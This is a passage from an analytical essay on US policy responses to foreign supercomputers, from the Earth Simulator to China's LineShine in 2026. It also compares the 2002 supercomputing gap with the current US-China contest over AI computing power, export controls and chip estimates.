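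No task force or act of Congress followed. Livermore had chosen its next IBM machine, Sequoia, in early 2009, and Sequoia took first place in June 2012. Fugaku, K's successor, was received even more calmly. It took the lead in June 2020, running 2.8 times as fast as Summit, and held it until Oak Ridge's Frontier passed an exaflop/s in 2022. The energy department had already signed contracts for three exascale machines, including Frontier, in 2019.

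In 2002, American climate scientists had no computer comparable to the Earth Simulator and no firm prospect of one. By 2011, Oak Ridge had a large civilian machine and had already planned its replacement. This difference seems to explain the calmer American reaction in 2011 at least as well as friendship with Japan, which was also an ally in 2002.

### Why China stopped submitting

In late 2019 China had more than 220 computers on the TOP500 list, almost twice as many as the United States. In November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The number fell because Chinese laboratories and companies stopped submitting results and their older machines gradually dropped off the list. Hardly anyone thinks that Chinese computing itself shrank.

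Sources differ on when China stopped submitting Linpack results. Jon Peddie Research (2026), a consultancy, says that China had submitted none since 2019. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* (2026), says the submissions stopped in 2023, after years of export controls. The two dates may refer to different events, since the national laboratories appear to have begun withholding their best machines before companies stopped entering ordinary commercial clusters.

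China's government has not explained the decision publicly. The usual explanation is that publicity risked further American restrictions. The US Commerce Department had named Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 when it restricted their builders in 2015. It added more Chinese supercomputer developers to the Entity List in 2019 and several more national supercomputing centres, including the one in Shenzhen, in 2021. A TOP500 entry describes a machine's processors and network, which could help American officials decide whom to restrict next.

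Reports in 2021 credited two unlisted Chinese machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, with more than an exaflop/s on Linpack. If the reports were right, China reached that speed about a year before Frontier, and the official ranking in those years was wrong. American policymakers would then have had more reason for alarm than in 2010 or 2013, but there was no announcement of the kind that usually triggers it.

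### LineShine

LineShine entered the list in first place on 23 June 2026. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan, the Livermore weapons computer that had led since November 2024. The top ten did not change in November, and TOP500 reported no other big system from China.

LineShine's lead again depends on the benchmark. It was 26% faster than El Capitan on HPCG and 22% faster on Linpack. On a benchmark that allows the less precise arithmetic common in AI, it came fourth at 7.92 exaflop/s, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. It also did about 15% less computing per watt than El Capitan.

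LineShine has no graphics processors, which provide most of the speed of nearly all the other leading machines. ABC News' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026), an Associated Press report, described LineShine's processors as conventional computer chips. That is a little misleading, because each of its 45,360 LX2 processors has 304 cores with built-in circuits for the vector and matrix arithmetic that other machines do on graphics processors. Designers in China developed the chip around an instruction set licensed from the British company Arm. Dongarra, who inspected the machine, wrote that its builders had not stated who made the chip or by what process. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much China still depends on foreign manufacturing equipment.

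LineShine's chief designer is Lu Yutong, who presented the replacement for Tianhe-2's missing Intel chips eleven years earlier. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits the machine to Lu's team there.

Dongarra linked LineShine to American limits on graphics processors and chipmaking machines, which he said had caused China to invest in its own designs, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. Popa (2026), in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, called LineShine "a direct answer" to the controls. The dates fit this explanation better than they did for TaihuLight, since the Shenzhen centre had been under restrictions since 2021 and hardware development began in 2023. Still, China had been designing its own supercomputer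 processors for well over a decade by then, so the controls probably changed the scale and urgency of the work more than its direction.

Specialists were surprised that China had submitted the machine, not that it had built one, since Dongarra and others had long assumed that it had machines capable of first place. "The surprise is that they wanted the acknowledgment," said Addison Snell, an industry analyst. Dongarra's hosts told him that LineShine had been built without government funding, so they felt free to enter it. That is hard to reconcile with its location in a national supercomputing centre, but it does suggest that state-funded projects were subject to some kind of ban on entering.

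The builders also wanted scientific recognition. Researchers submitted 14 entries based on LineShine for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, and for its climate counterpart. Six became finalists. One project simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice on a 1-kilometre grid, at about one simulated year per day. The Earth Simulator's record run in 2002 covered only the atmosphere, on a grid of about 10 kilometres.

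Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, told Reuters that China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. He said LineShine would fall out of the top five if the list included the fastest private AI systems, most of which are not entered. But he also called the freedom to make and sell ordinary processors for China a "loophole" and wanted stronger controls on them.

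No American funding, congressional hearing or export rule that officials tied to LineShine had come to light by early December 2026. Three measures came close enough in time to invite confusion:

- President Donald Trump signed an executive order on quantum computing on 22 June, the day before the list came out.
- In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments for the Genesis Mission, which combines AI with the energy department's supercomputers. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, traces it to an order of November 2025, seven months before LineShine's debut.
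- In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes this as a response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

Five months is a short time to pass a new law or budget, but in 2002 the energy department's advisers reported within six weeks. No comparable response to LineShine is known.

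### What goes with a strong response

The size of a machine's lead is a poor guide to how the United States will react. K was six times as fast as the best American machine but had no visible effect on policy, while the president mentioned Tianhe-1A, which was less than 50% faster, in his address to Congress.

Whether the leading country was a rival or an ally seems to have affected the kind of US response more than its strength. The United States restricted exports only to China, but it discussed new spending after both Chinese and Japanese successes. The alarm of 2002, which concerned an ally, produced the most elaborate official reaction of the seven cases.

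Surprise explains the reactions somewhat better. The Earth Simulator was faster than expected, and TaihuLight's homegrown processors surprised many outsiders. But the United States had already lost first place when K arrived, and specialists had been expecting something like LineShine for years.

An organised group with a plan was present nearly every time, because the energy department always has a next machine in mind. World Trade Scanner reports that strong Chinese and Japanese systems have regularly led the department and other agencies to push for more money. Whether the plan already had funding may matter more. Civilian supercomputing in 2002 and exascale in 2010 lacked funding, and their supporters could cite a foreign success when asking for it. By the time of Fugaku, the exascale contracts had been signed, and the Genesis Mission was under way before LineShine. K fits this explanation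 less well, because the exascale plan was still short of money in 2011 and K does not seem to have helped it.

With only seven cases, one can always explain an exception by adding another condition. For K, one could add that it took first place from China, so Americans had nothing new to lose. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, more than twice the number of machines. The cases are also not independent, since the same agencies and often the same people reacted to several of them. A fairer test would compare what agencies planned to spend before each foreign machine appeared with what they received afterwards.

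## The US-China contest over AI computing power compared with 2002

Sputnik is still the usual comparison in arguments about AI. On 26 January 2025 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a language model that anyone could download, six days earlier. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its stock market value.

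No writer on AI policy appears to have discussed the Earth Simulator at length as a precedent, so neither side of the debate has made the comparison below. The closest published argument is in *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025), a history of how five countries used the first electronic computers to forecast the weather.

### Replies to the Sputnik claim

In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts defined a Sputnik moment as one when another country surpasses American capabilities. DeepSeek's R1 did not surpass them. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips bought before the United States restricted them in October 2023, and its founder called access to chips the company's biggest challenge. DeepSeek also published its models, so American companies could copy the improvements and apply them with far more computing power.

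Yasir Atalan gave two further reasons to reject the comparison with Sputnik in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary for CSIS, a Washington think tank. DeepSeek depended on American hardware, whereas the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help. AI also advances through a stream of releases that competitors learn from, so a single release settles little. Tim Fist, a technology policy specialist, also rejected the comparison in testimony to the House science committee in 2025.

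Part of the shock came from a reported training cost of $5.6 million for the model underlying R1. That figure left out hardware purchases, staff and experiments. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the real cost at about $1.6 billion.

The Earth Simulator fit the name better than R1 by Roberts's definition, because it did surpass every American computer on climate work.

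### Counting AI computing power

Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, which are precise to about 16 decimal digits. AI models can use much less precise 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and AI accelerators get most of their speed from this lower precision. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Linpack speeds, but Eagle's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is almost seven times Fugaku's.

Analysts usually convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's and multiply the result by the number of chips, so each chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5.

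The results depend on the yardstick, much as they did in 2002:

| Yardstick | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators, projection for end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 |
| Known AI supercomputers, 16-bit peak, March 2025 | 910 exaflop/s | 190 exaflop/s | 5 |
| The same machines in H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 8 |
| Share of world AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
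| Ownership, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% (all companies) | 13 |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 14 |

The first row comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas. It counts a slow chip the same as a fast one, and its Chinese total includes deliveries that later export rules interrupted. The next two rows come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), whose dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The ratio rises from 5 to 8 between these two rows although the machines are the same, probably because American owners have more of the newer chips that gain extra speed at 8-bit precision.

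The newest national estimate gives the United States 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%. It appeared in October 2026 in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The figure for China includes the chips it makes itself. In November, Dan Wang likewise put the American advantage at roughly sevenfold in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The gap was still widening, as the United States acquired 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had about 18% of the world's AI chips, but they were slower than average.

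The ownership figures are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a follow-up analysis. Smuggling may account for most of the gap between Chinese companies' 5% share and China's national share of 10%. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million and a recorded Chinese share of a little over 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in another 660,000 through 2025, which would raise China's share to 8 or 9%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

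All these figures are peak speeds. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented, so developers preferred Western chips when they could get them. The American lead in usable computing power is therefore probably larger than the table shows. In 2002 the gap between peak and sustained speed put the United States at a disadvantage.

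### Why the TOP500 misses most AI machines

Companies owned about 40% of the AI supercomputing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. They have little reason to enter the TOP500. A Linpack run takes an expensive machine away from paying work, and publishing the result reveals the machine's size to competitors. The test also measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI companies hardly use.

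In March 2025 El Capitan led the TOP500 but had 22% of the 16-bit speed of Colossus, a machine in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built for AI. Colossus 2, now the world's largest AI data centre, has nearly six times the capacity of Colossus, so El Capitan would have roughly 4% of Colossus 2's capacity. LineShine's first place is therefore almost no evidence about who leads in AI computing.

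### The two situations side by side

| | Supercomputing in 2002 | AI computing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was ahead | Japan in the fastest machine, the United States in total | The United States in both |
| Relations between the two | Allies | Rivals |
| Who paid for the largest machines | Governments | Companies |
| Main uses | Climate science, weapons, other research | Training and running commercial AI models |
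| Evidence | Published plans and a public ranking | Customs records, satellite images, company accounts |
| American policy | Build more | Build more and deny chips to China |

The most important difference is that Americans now worry about keeping a lead in AI computing, whereas in 2002 they worried about catching up on a measure where they had fallen behind. China is now the country short of large machines.

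Money is also less scarce than it was in 2002, when the energy department's advisers wanted an extra $150 million a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 4,500 times what the advisers wanted, before adjusting for inflation. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years (Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). An alarm in Washington can add little to American spending. The government has more influence over power supply, building permits and exports, and the Carnegie Endowment identified electricity grids, permits and local opposition as the main threats to the American lead.

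Private ownership also changes who can use the machines. In 2003 the energy department could offer outside scientists a tenth of its Berkeley computer. University researchers can rent AI chips today, but Pilz and colleagues found that renting more than a few thousand at once could be too expensive for them, even for short periods.

In 1997, American planners could read the Earth Simulator's budget and launch date, but nobody outside China has equivalent information about Chinese AI computing. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates national totals from customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. It estimated the size of the Horinger data centre, in Inner Mongolia, partly from satellite images and the site's cooling equipment (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*).

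Trade records can also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Harithas expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses, and thinks the United States may discover major advances one or two years late. So a surprise like that of April 2002 is more likely in AI, though a hidden cluster would have to be enormous to change the national totals.

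### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and Washington restricted those in October 2023. In 2025 it tightened the rules on their successor, the H20, which interrupted Nvidia's official exports.

Washington then loosened the rules for a better chip, the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to export it to China if exporters could show that American customers would not face shortages. But in spring 2026 Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, reported in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Nvidia had apparently sold no H200s in China. China's government required companies to get its approval before buying them.

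In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. According to Epoch AI, the controls still generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in data centres abroad.

The H200 decision could more than double China's AI computing power. The chip has the same peak speed as an H100, with more memory. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million H200s in a year. China could not make that much computing power itself before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is fast memory. Even if China smuggled in ten times its own supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output (Epoch AI).

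It is less clear how much of the existing gap the controls have caused. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that they made computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. Together, these differences would produce a gap of about 6.4 to 1 in new computing power, with lower spending contributing a factor of 4 and higher prices a factor of 1.6. This probably understates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies cannot spend money on chips that no one is allowed to sell them. But even without the controls, China would probably have been well behind.

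The closest parallel from the Earth Simulator's time is the American antidumping duties on Japanese vector machines, which were meant to protect Cray but set NCAR's climate scientists back years. China's approval rule for the H200 could similarly help Huawei while its customers wait.

Yang's history contains a better precedent for export controls. In 1948 Washington signalled that it would tightly restrict computer exports, so Sweden built its own machines. One of them, BESK, was briefly the world's fastest in 1953, and the next year Sweden became the first country to produce real-time weather forecasts by computer. Its computer industry did not survive competition from IBM after the United States relaxed the controls in the 1960s. This supports the argument that selling American chips freely would hold back Chinese ones. But Sweden needed only a few years to build a world-class computer,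 while China has spent much longer trying to make the most advanced chips. China's approval rule also suggests that it would not leave its market open to Nvidia as Sweden did to IBM.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission looks more like the American response of 2002. In his order, President Trump compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The energy department is to open its laboratories' scientific data to AI models and apply them to problems such as fusion power and new materials. The department had already announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, at Argonne National Laboratory.

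The programme gives government scientists access to large machines, as the Oak Ridge programme did after 2004. But its commitments of more than $5 billion are less than 1% of what the big technology companies will spend this year, so it will hardly affect the national totals. The energy department owned the largest American machines in 2002, but it now depends on companies that build larger ones for themselves.

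### Is computing power the right yardstick?

Harithas argues that computing power should be the main measure of technological competition between the two countries. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and he expects a leading model to need millions by 2030. He adds that national totals can be misleading, because training a competitive model requires enough chips in one project. China could have far less computing power overall and still supply one laboratory with enough chips to train such a model.

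This distinction also mattered in 2002, when the United States led in total computing power but had no single machine suited to long climate runs. Training a large AI model resembles such a run, while serving millions of users can be divided among many smaller machines. In 2025, Harithas thought China might keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000–500,000 chips. The Horinger site, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, does not support that view so far, although China may have larger sites that outsiders have not found.

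Lennart Heim predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would catch up that year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. He thought that advantage would matter more for economic change than how the models compared. Wang estimated in November 2026 that American laboratories were still six to nine months ahead. Graylin put the lead at two or three months, down from 12–14 months, even though Washington had been tightening its controls.

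Both estimates are much smaller than the gap in hardware. The largest American site reached Horinger's present size in August 2024 (Epoch AI), so by that measure China was more than two years behind. One explanation, from the AI Futures Project, is that ideas for using computing power efficiently spread quickly between companies and countries. Chinese laboratories can also train their models on the answers of American models. Computing power had diminishing returns in climate science too.

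Graylin concludes that denying chips to China is a poor basis for a strategy, since models are becoming cheap and interchangeable and the gains go to whoever uses them most widely. He gives the example of the American military, which can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work. That is longer than any of these estimates of the American lead. But the narrowing lead he describes does not show that controls fail, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with more chips.

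Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* divides the industry into eight layers, from raw materials and energy to devices and applications, and finds that Washington's focus on chips, cloud computing and models makes the United States look stronger than it is. China is stronger in magnets, batteries and many connected devices, and could restrict supplies that American robot makers need. But Rhodium also reports that China's leading AI companies repeatedly name a shortage of computing power as a core constraint.

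The events of 2002 give both sides some support. Japan's lead made a practical difference to climate modellers, but it rested on one machine, and American companies still dominated the wider industry. Similarly, the United States could have a large lead in AI chips while China leads in batteries and robots.

Rhodium's result also depends heavily on which countries are counted together. It groups the United States with allies including Japan, which in 2002 would have put the Earth Simulator on the American side. American climate scientists would still have needed permission to use it or a way to buy a similar machine. Today the United States depends on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips, so part of the American lead depends on access to an ally's factories.

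Computing power may matter more now than in 2002, mainly because AI can help with AI research. Faster climate runs did not help NEC design its next computer. The AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in research talent from AI and found that it would speed up progress only 25-fold, because researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. If that is right, a lead in chips could grow into a lasting lead in AI, and a delay of a few months could matter. Graylin doubts that any such lead would last, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.
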